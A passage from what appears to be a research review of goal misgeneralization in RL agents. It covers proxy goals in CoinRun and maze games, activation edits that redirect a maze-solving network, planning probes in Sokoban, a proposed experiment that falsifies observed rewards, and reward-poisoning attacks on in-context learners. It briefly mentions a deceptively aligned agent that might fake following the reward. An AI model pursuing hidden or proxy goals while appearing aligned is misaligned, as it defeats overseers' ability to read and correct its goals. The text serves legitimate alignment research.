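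To find out whether the actor was heading for the wall too, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent that was heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, while the actor carried on.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to learn different patterns when several fit the data. This may be because their tasks differ. The critic has to output a number that rises as the coin gets closer, so it needs a landmark that shows how near the end is, and the wall is a reliable one. The actor only has to output the next move, and moving right is nearly always correct, even beside the wall, so it needs no landmark.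 Training never included the area beyond the wall, and nothing forced the two to produce consistent outputs there.

Reading an agent's goal from one of its components can be misleading. An observer relying on the critic's estimates would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall, but it never did. The test also can't show whether the actor's goal is "move right" or "reach the right-hand edge of the world", because either goal would take it through the wall.

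### Cheese, keys and shields

In the second game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the upper right corner throughout training and in a random place during testing. The mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese.

They then trained further agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around that corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide. The agents may have kept relying on location because a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese and gains little by looking for it earlier.

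The keys-and-chests game involves a different kind of proxy, a step needed to earn the reward. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses them up to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test levels reversed that ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen.

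The inventory episodes suggest that the agent was responding to the appearance of a key rather than to its usefulness or to a fixed place. The extra keys also work like the test for intention that Ward and colleagues propose, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent still works towards it. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have no reason to collect more once it had enough for the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training may favour key-collecting because the agent encounters keys more often than rewards, which makes keys easier to learn from.

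Shah and colleagues report a similar result in a grid world where apples earn a point, monsters chase the agent and take away a point on contact, and shields destroy monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. In training it had been rewarded for apples but never for shields. It could also see the whole grid, so it could have told that no monsters were left. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which did experience grids without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes, picking up shields at roughly the rate of a random agent once the monsters were gone.

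### How much variety is enough

These last two agents differed only in the length of their training episodes, so the range of training situations probably caused the different behaviour. The CoinRun experiments give stronger evidence for the same conclusion. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents became far more likely to go for the coin, and more randomization strengthened the effect. Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions where the coin could appear, both in training and at test. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere in the level.

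The 2% figure is not a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar grid games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. With ordinary training, such levels had to make up about 10% of the total for agents to learn the intended goal in two of the games, a maze where the proxy was a corner and a version of keys and chests. Only about 1% was needed in the third, where the proxy was a dish that normally held the cheese.

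An agent can learn the wrong goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the right one. Suppose scores in each level range from 0 to 1. If only 1% of levels separate the two goals, an agent that always pursues the proxy as well as possible loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score may therefore produce that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, but their result shows only that the wrong goal is possible. Which goal the agent learns depends on the network and the training algorithm.

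They also tested a remedy based on *regret*, the difference between the best achievable score in a level and the agent's actual score. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret. Training that keeps returning to high-regret levels therefore concentrates on those that separate the goals, even if nobody has identified the proxy. With the corner proxy, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the original levels separated the goals. When a program supplied the exact best score, the most flexible method worked in all three games at every positive share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

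Without the exact achievable score, the same method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. It had to estimate that score from the best one so far, and agents rarely open many chests by chance where chests are scarce. The remedy also needs at least a few separating levels at the start, or a way to create them.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tracked a mouse's behaviour as it trained in an open 11-by-11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a uniformly random position in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then moved reliably towards the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way. Only in the last stage did it go straight to the cheese. So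 it learned a location rule first, even though the cheese was placed randomly in most episodes.

Elliott and colleagues explain the order by a trade-off between performance and simplicity. For an idealized learner that has seen n episodes, they prove that the appeal of a type of policy depends, under certain conditions, on the quantity

nG + λ log n,

where a lower value is better, G is the policy's average regret and λ measures its complexity. A simple policy with high regret can win while n is small. The better but more complex policy takes over at about the n for which n / log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

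The timing of the switch depends on how varied the levels are. In an invented example, seeking the cheese is 30 units more complex than going to the corner, and going to the corner adds 0.5 to the regret in each level that separates the two goals. If 10% of levels separate them, the average difference in regret is 0.05, and the switch comes after about 5,100 episodes. If only 1% do, it comes after about 67,000. A rare kind of level might therefore take much longer to have an effect.

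In Elliott and colleagues' experiments, the estimated complexity did rise sharply at each transition as regret fell, but nobody has yet established exactly how the idealized learner relates to ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that training for substantially longer made agents only slightly more robust in the game with the dish, so longer training may not make up for a lack of variety.

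### Colour or shape

In their other maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, it went for the gem 89% of the time. They left out trials in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The obvious interpretation is that the agent had learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

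Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found a more specific explanation. They first noticed that the game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent sees it. This made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the original test was somewhat uneven. They redrew the objects in pure colours, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels.

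They also set a baseline with an invisible object. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing a target 80% of the time as a full preference. Most of the 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others preferred the gem.

This happens because the network receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so the network can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid without combining them. On a black background, the test objects appear in the three grids as follows.

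| Choice offered at test | Visible in the red grid | Visible in the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line or yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line or green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that relies on the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green instead, the agent sees both objects, and the line has the shape it was trained on. The same agent would therefore seem to choose by colour in one test and by shape in the other. With black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red and a green line, although many had no strong preference and probably used both grids. An agent's choice between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between a red line and a yellow gem.

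Changing only the random seed could also produce rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing a single agent for more episodes would not have revealed this variation between seeds, because it only measures that agent's behavior more precisely.

By contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that overall, shape usually had more influence than colour, though this depended on the object. They trained agents to reach objects in four shapes and three colours (red, blue and black), then tested them on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which also included a new colour and two new shapes, with 100 episodes per pair. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond mainly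 sought red things.

The two studies used different colours, shapes, backgrounds and image sizes, so their results don't contradict each other. But together they make it hard to defend a general claim that such agents favour colour or shape. The features an agent learns to use depend on which ones its network can detect most easily in a particular set of pictures.

Brown and Young also tested whether each agent's choices were consistent with one another. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which object the agent will reach more often. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents whose preferences they analysed had seen only one object at a time during training.

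Goals from earlier training also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young's mathematical model may explain this. In the model, each object has a value v for the agent, and the probability that the agent goes to an object is proportional to eᵛ. Going to neither object is also an option, with v = 0. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level and changes the values of other objects only to the extent that they resemble it.

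With Brown and Young's fitted parameters, and assuming each stage runs until the values settle, the blue diamond reaches a value of 1.43 in the first stage. Training on the red cross then lowers this only slightly, to 1.17, because the two objects share no features and the diamond never appears in the second stage. The cross ends at 1.43. When offered both, the agent should choose the cross 50% of the time and the diamond 38%. An agent trained only on the cross should choose the diamond 3% of the time. The model does not fit perfectly, and Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed and one type of network. But a version that used only the most recent stage predicted the agents' choices markedly worse.

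### What moving the target can separate

Moving an object without changing its appearance shows whether its position controls the agent's behaviour. In the corner maze, this distinguishes an agent that goes to a remembered location from one that recognizes cheese in the picture. The gem and line tests do the same for features of appearance, and the permeable wall test distinguishes between two descriptions of a direction. These tests work only for features that the experimenter thought to vary. For example, the 89% result seemed to be about yellow until Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked at the colour grids.

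The tests also need an agent that stays competent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) applies a related method to Atari games. It alters the console's memory to produce simpler variants, and uses them to argue that trained agents rely on shortcuts. An agent that does badly in a simpler game must have depended on something the change removed, but that could be either a goal or a cue its skills needed. CoinRun is more informative because the agent still gets past the monsters and reaches a recognizable destination that isn't the coin.

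None of this shows that an agent infers its goal. An agent trained with coins in random places changes its route whenever the coin moves, but like the grid-world agent that always seeks red, it takes only the target's location from its input. "Go right" and "get the coin" can therefore both be stored goals, and adding variety to the training levels replaces the first with the second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise describe their remedy as getting the agent to internalize the correct goal.

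The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments had little opportunity to infer their goal from their inputs. They had no memory and didn't observe their reward, so they couldn't try several objects and learn which one gave reward. Any signal indicating the goal would have had to be in the current image, and the designers didn't put one there.

The agents could still have inferred their target in one way. In a maze that always contains a single object, "go to whatever object is there" gets as much reward as "go to the red cross", and it takes the target from the picture. Tests with unfamiliar objects can distinguish the two rules. Brown and Young found that their agents typically didn't pursue most of these objects, which counts against the broader rule. However, agents whose training goals had included a greater variety of colours and shapes pursued more of them.

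## Looking inside a maze-solving network

Moving the cheese shows whether an agent's route depends on it, but not how the network turns a picture of cheese into a route. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the mechanism by recording activations in one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, then changing some of them while the network was running.

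The network has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese appeared at random within the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top-right corner, and in a few mazes reaches neither.

### Predicting where the mouse will go

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom left, and its routes to the cheese and to the corner may overlap before splitting at what Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then dropped the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

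A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, did better with three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. It predicted correctly in 82.4% of mazes that were not used to fit it, making a little over a third fewer errors. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

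Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in a blog post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, illustrate how much the corner matters. The mouse makes a four-square detour to get cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't make a two-square detour in another maze where the cheese is farther from the corner.

The straight-line distance to the cheese is a surprising predictor, because a mouse that wanted only to collect its reward quickly would consider the number of steps to the cheese, not how close it looks through a wall. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it. They are less confident in this predictor than in the number of steps, and in a second set of mazes it did not improve some of the regressions.

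They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. This would make the mouse like the grid-world agent that stores several goals and uses the sign to choose between them. The regression alone can't establish that, since a single rule that gives cheese more weight near the corner would produce similar statistics.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

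A convolutional layer slides small filters across a picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. One filter's responses, or activations, form a grid called a *channel*, in which each position corresponds to a part of the maze. Mini and colleagues examined a layer of 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel had 16 by 16 activations, making 32,768 in all. In channel 55, the activations were positive where the cheese was and mostly negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved when the cheese moved. The researchers identified eleven channels that followed the cheese in this way, judging by eye.

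A channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so the researchers tested the channels by *resampling*. They ran the network on maze A and on maze B, which had different walls. They then ran it on A again, replaced the values in the eleven channels with those from B, and let the network finish its computation. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse in A should act as if the cheese were where it is in B.

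Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels must carry a little information besides the cheese's location, because otherwise the 11% would be zero. The 40% need not be close to 100%, because the same first move is often right for two different cheese locations.

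Another measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese in B was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other channels chosen at random as a control, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, which shows that sensitivity to the cheese's location is not common to the whole layer. Mini and colleagues had expected a larger contrast for the cheese channels. But an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few junctions, because in a corridor the sensible move is often the same wherever the cheese is.

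### Redirecting the mouse with one number

If the rest of the network uses the positive patch in channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false patch should misdirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel to +5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand on a single maze, and left the rest of the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

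To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. For a target t steps away, they calculated a *path probability*,

P = [π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ)]^(1/t),

where each factor is the probability that the mouse makes the correct next move on the direct route. Taking the t-th root gives an average per step, so that near and distant squares are comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. It rose to 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

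These numbers are probabilities per move, not rates of reaching the target. A mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695. It could reach the target more often, because it can turn back after a mistake.

The edit did not work everywhere, and it was least effective for squares far from the route between the bottom left and the top right, where the unedited mouse also seldom goes. In a comment under the blog post, one of the team guessed that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time, but had not run the statistics. Real cheese attracted the mouse to a square more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network also detects cheese in ways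 they had not found.

### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

The blog post described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter asked why it was not simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since one would expect the agent's belief, rather than its motivation, to change when the cheese moves.

For a network, a belief can mean an internal value that tracks some fact about the world, and a desire can mean whatever determines how the network uses that value. Changing either one can change behaviour. A thirsty person goes to the garden if they come to believe the water is there, but stays where they are if they stop being thirsty, even though they still know where the water is. So when an edit redirects the mouse, we can't tell from that alone whether it changed a belief or a desire.

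The authors replied first that the channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but the effect of editing channel 42 seemed confined to certain parts of the maze. They suggested that each channel starts a slightly different computation that encourages the mouse to seek cheese under slightly different conditions. Their second reply was that any motivation must consist of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the whole part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a target, where the target follows the cheese whenever there is any. On that definition, an edit that changes where the agent "thinks" the cheese is located also changes its motivation.

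The commenter agreed that motivations reduce to simpler operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it is hard to tell which false belief will lead it to put the red balls in the blue basket. Editing its values, if one could find them, might produce that behavior directly. The authors accepted this and said they were mainly interested in how training forms motivations.

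The disagreement is partly about words, but the two interpretations also make different predictions, and another of the team's experiments provides some evidence. With the mouse at its starting square, they recorded the network's activations with and without the cheese, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. They then either subtracted this vector from the activations at every later step or added it.

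| Intervention | Expected if it changes a belief | Expected if it changes a desire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The mouse acts as if no cheese were there | The mouse cares less about cheese anywhere | In many mazes, the mouse acts as if the cheese were hidden |
| Use a vector from another maze | Works only if the cheese is in a similar place | Works wherever the cheese is | Works if the cheese is within about two squares of its original place |
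| Add the cheese vector | Little change, since the network already registers the cheese | Stronger pursuit of cheese | No effect on the probability of moving towards the cheese |

All three results favour belief, but they are not conclusive. In a few mazes, subtracting the vector did not have the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the test of transfer between mazes was qualitative. The vector also covers all 128 channels, so the results are only indirect evidence about the eleven channels. The point about channel 42 is compatible with belief too, since different parts of the network may use the same information for different purposes.

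A sharper test would need an agent that uses the cheese's location for more than one purpose. Suppose designers trained a mouse to approach cheese in mazes with white walls and avoid it in mazes with grey walls. If channel 55 held a belief, a false patch would attract the mouse in white mazes and repel it in grey ones. If an edit changed a desire, it might make the mouse approach cheese in grey mazes too, wherever the cheese was. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied needed the cheese's location only to reach the cheese, so training put little pressure on the network to keep "the cheese is here" separate from "go here".

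### The pull towards the corner

Mini and colleagues also looked for the mouse's tendency to go to the top right. They edited a maze so that its open squares reached farther into that corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding the resulting "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner, so the two tendencies seem at least partly separable. The question about belief arises here too, because the top-right vector may simply encode the information that a path to the corner is open.

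Later work on the same network examined its last convolutional layer, where some channels seem to favor a move rather than mark a place. A high total in channel 121 favors moving up. In mazes like those in training, the cheese was almost always up when this total was high, and the mouse went up. With the cheese outside the training region, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time when the total was high, but the way up usually led to the corner instead. The channel still had the same effect on the mouse but no longer reliably indicated the cheese's direction.

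In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This confirms that the channel influences the mouse's moves. The result is weaker evidence that the channel represents a goal of reaching the top right, because suppressing any signal to go up should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

### Agents with several targets

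Because the maze contains only one object, an edit can change where the mouse goes but not what kind of object it seeks. Another Procgen game, Heist, has four kinds of target. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. In a follow-up to the maze study, a smaller network trained on Heist used the same channels for all four targets, at different levels of activation.

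In the follow-up, the agent was in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm. It took the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 instead made it take the red key first 52% of the time.

This may be a change of desire, since the agent seeks a different object although none of the objects have moved. It may instead be a change in the agent's belief about its progress. Activations in this network also rise during a normal game as the agent collects each key, so raising them all may put the network in the state it would be in if the agent already had the blue key. The agent would then follow its usual order from there. But this doesn't explain why the agent sought the red key when the activations were lower than normal. Large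 edits can also push a network into states it never reaches on its own, so they may redirect the agent through a mechanism it doesn't normally use to choose its target.

### Plans in Sokoban

Even a complete record of what an agent is about to do may not include its goal. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Three studies examined Sokoban-playing networks of the same design, which have a memory and run their three layers three times before each move. Training rewarded the networks for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and penalized them slightly for every step.

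Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They call a plan *causally represented* if a simple model can predict it from the network's activations and if changing those activations changes the actions accordingly. Their simple models were linear probes, which predict a feature from a weighted sum of activations. They scored each probe by F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100.

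| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that had the intended effect, on average | In the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Which target will receive the next box | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figure for box directions counts an edit as successful if the researchers could make the box go in at least one of the three directions the network had not chosen, without immediately getting it stuck. The box-direction probe reads a plan that the network uses. The probe for the next target is less accurate and has little influence on the agent's moves.

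Even a perfect probe for the next target would reveal only part of the plan. The overall goal, putting boxes on targets, is the same in every level. A probe learns by comparing examples in which a feature differs, so it can't learn to detect a goal that never varies. This is a general obstacle to finding stored goals by probing activations, because a goal stored in the weights stays the same across inputs.

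The networks did show signs of a goal that outlasts any particular plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed an agent's plan without changing the outcome. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They used the directions their probes had learned for two edits, marking the short route as "never" and pointing the agent or the box towards the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

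The edits worked in 90% to 99% of the levels for the agent's own route and in 56% to 81% for the box's route, depending on the layer edited. Vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, worked in at most 34%. After a successful edit, the agent followed a different plan but still finished with every box on a target. An observer who had decoded both plans would know how the agent's next few intended moves had changed, but would have no evidence that its goal had changed.

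### From the plan to the rule that makes it

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to examine the weights that produce the plan and found that they could read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 contained parts of the agent's or a box's future path. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel meant that a box on that square would move right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

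The weights build a path in stages. Some filters respond to boxes and targets in the picture and start short path segments beside them. Others extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. The same main components appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

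Part of the rule for what counts as a target is visible in this network's weights. Some of the filters that start the segments respond to the colour of the target squares in every level, because their weights are fixed. The network gets the targets' locations from the picture, but it learned to build paths that end at them during training.

The network's weights seem to make it settle on whichever path connects first. Short paths normally connect first because each path grows a square at a time, which would explain why the agent usually takes the shortest route. An observer might instead conclude that it prefers short routes, since each step is penalized. But when Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in, it chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares left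 and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. They argue that the strength of a path in the channels works somewhat like an estimate of its value. The evidence that the network plans is strong, but it is less clear whether it explicitly represents an objective. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for a representation of each plan's value without finding one. The path channels do not record the penalty for a long route, and the later analysis does not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

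### What an edit adds to moving the target

Moving the cheese changes the picture, so every part of the network can respond. Editing channel 55 changes just one value between the picture and the action, while the picture stays the same. If the mouse then turns around, information about the target must be able to enter the decision at that point. Resampling also shows how much of the effect depends on the cheese rather than the walls, which is hard to tell from the mouse's routes alone.

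A failed edit is harder to interpret because the network may hold the same information in several places. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, for example, reports that researchers could decode the goal's position from a language model but could not easily redirect the model by changing a single layer.

In the notation used for the grid world, the weights determine a function f that turns a signal into a goal. These edits change the input to f but not f itself. The false patch attracts the mouse only because later weights turn a patch in that channel into movement towards it. Once the experimenter stops editing, the mouse returns to its old behaviour. The mouse therefore takes its target's location from the input, while its tendency to approach cheese is stored in the weights.

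## Changing the reward or task signal that an agent observes

The agents in the CoinRun and maze experiments never observed their own reward. In 2019 Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment in which the agent does observe its reward and the experimenter then falsifies what it observes. He wanted to learn how much training stores goals in an agent's weights and how much the agent infers them from its inputs.

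### The proposed experiment

In Hubinger's design, the agent's inputs include the reward for its previous step, and the agent needs a memory to track its rewards over several steps. After training, the experimenter alters the reward that the agent observes and measures whether the agent keeps earning the original reward or starts earning the altered one.

Two further agents serve as comparisons. One never observes a reward, and the other observes the next step's reward, so before each move its inputs include the reward for every available action. Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the observed reward, or passing it through a function such as a neural network with random weights.

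Hubinger expected an agent whose goal was stored by training either to do well only on the original reward or to do badly on both the original and the altered reward. An agent that infers its goal from the reward should do well only on the altered one.

Suppose an agent stands on a grey square between a red tile and a blue tile. On each of ten turns it visits red, visits blue or stays put, and after a visit it returns to the grey square. During training, a visit to red always earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. In the test, the true reward stays the same, but the agent observes a 1 after visiting blue and a 0 after anything else.

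| Agent | Behaviour in the test | Original reward | Altered reward | Verdict on Hubinger's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored goal, unaffected by the number | Visits red ten times | 10 | 0 | Stored |
| Inferred goal, tries something else after a 0 | Visits red once, then blue nine times | 1 | 9 | Inferred |
| Stored goal, disrupted by the unexpected 0 | Visits red once, then stays put | 1 | 0 | Stored |
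| Inferred goal, never learned to explore | Visits red once, then stays put | 1 | 0 | Stored, wrongly |

The last two agents show why failure at both rewards is ambiguous. A 0 never followed a visit to red in training, so this input may make a network with a stored goal produce useless actions. But an agent might equally have learned to start with red, return to whatever has given a reward, and stay put if nothing has. That agent infers its goal from the reward, but it never practised looking for alternatives because red was always rewarded in training.

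An experimenter could tell these two explanations apart by moving the agent onto blue once and letting it observe the reward of 1. An agent that infers its goal should then keep going back to blue, while a disrupted agent with a stored goal has no reason to. The comparison agent that observes the next step's reward doesn't have this problem, because it can see without exploring that blue is rewarded. If it infers its goal from the rewards it observes, it will visit blue on all ten turns. The agent that observes no reward receives the same inputs in the test as in training, so it is a baseline for how reliably this kind of network visits red when nothing disturbs it.

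Training the agent with a noisy reward would make the altered reward less likely to disrupt it, because the agent would sometimes have seen a 0 after visiting red. But a noisy reward is also weaker evidence, so an agent that infers its goal would take longer to switch. Suppose the observed reward is wrong a tenth of the time, and the agent starts out 99% sure that red is the rewarded tile. Each 0 after a visit to red multiplies the odds in favour of blue by nine. After two of them the agent should still favour red, by 99 to 81, and only the third should make it switch. An experimenter who stopped after three turns would have seen only visits to red and would wrongly conclude that the goal was stored.

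Even a clear switch to blue would not reveal why the agent follows the reward, since a deceptively aligned agent might switch too.

Nobody appears to have published the experiment as Hubinger described it. An important difference in most of the closest studies is that their agents trained on many reward functions instead of one.

### Constant and varied rewards

In the two-tile task, training gives the agent no reason to look at the reward it observes. Suppose instead that red pays in a share p of the training episodes and blue pays in the rest, and that nothing but the reward shows which kind of episode it is. An agent that always visits red earns 10p on average. An agent that starts with red and switches to blue after a 0 earns 10 when red pays and 9 when blue pays, which averages 9 + p. Reading the reward is therefore worth

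(9 + p) − 10p = 9(1 − p)

points per episode. If the two tiles pay equally often, that is 4.5 points out of a possible 10. If red pays in 99% of episodes, it is 0.09 points, and if red always pays, it is nothing. A constant reward doesn't stop an agent from learning to follow the number, but whether it does so then depends on the network and the training algorithm. Hubinger's experiment would examine exactly this case.

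In *meta-reinforcement learning*, researchers train one agent on many tasks with different rewards so that it learns to adapt to new tasks. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the tasks as having the same states and actions but possibly different rewards and rules for how actions change the state. In 2016, Duan et al. and Wang et al. developed agents that adapt by using memory while their weights stay fixed. Many later agents use transformers, the type of network behind language models. These agents take the whole sequence of past actions, observations and rewards as input, as *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) explains.

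The transformer in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) was trained to imitate the training histories of other agents, then given new tasks in which the only clue to the goal's location was a reward of 0 or 1. Over as many as 1,000 episodes, it learned to reach the goal by trial and error while its weights stayed fixed. A goal location stored in the weights could not have produced this result.

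Such an agent has in effect already passed the test for an inferred goal. Suppose the rewarded location moves from the left corner to the right, and the agent observes its reward accurately. Its inputs are the same as if the reward had stayed on the left and an experimenter had falsified the agent's observations of it. The agent should follow false rewards as long as they resemble those of some training task. We would therefore learn most from running Hubinger's experiment on agents trained on a single reward function, but nobody seems to have done so.

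Training stores a rule for learning in a meta-reinforcement learning agent. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), a transformer was tested on 100 new tasks. It closely matched the algorithm it had learned from, and its results improved rapidly towards the best possible. The rule can also carry over to less familiar problems. The agent in *METTA* (2026) adapted to families of tasks that were absent from its training, and did substantially better than an agent built on Duan and colleagues' method. However, its internal representations of the new tasks were close to those of related training tasks, so it may have relied partly on recognizing a similar task, as early in-context learners seemed to do.

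### Falsified rewards in agents trained on many tasks

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, falsified the rewards that a trained agent observed. Their main task was a bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward around its own average. They trained a small transformer on many five-armed bandits to predict the best arm from a history of choices and rewards. During testing, an attacking program changed the observed reward in 40% of steps. It had learned how to change each arm's rewards so that the agent would receive as little true reward as possible.

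Over 500 choices, the agent's regret rose from 11.5 with accurate rewards to 59.4 under attack. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167, because the average reward is 5/6 for the best of five arms and 1/2 for a random arm. The false rewards had a large effect, but the agent still did much better than chance when measured by the true rewards.

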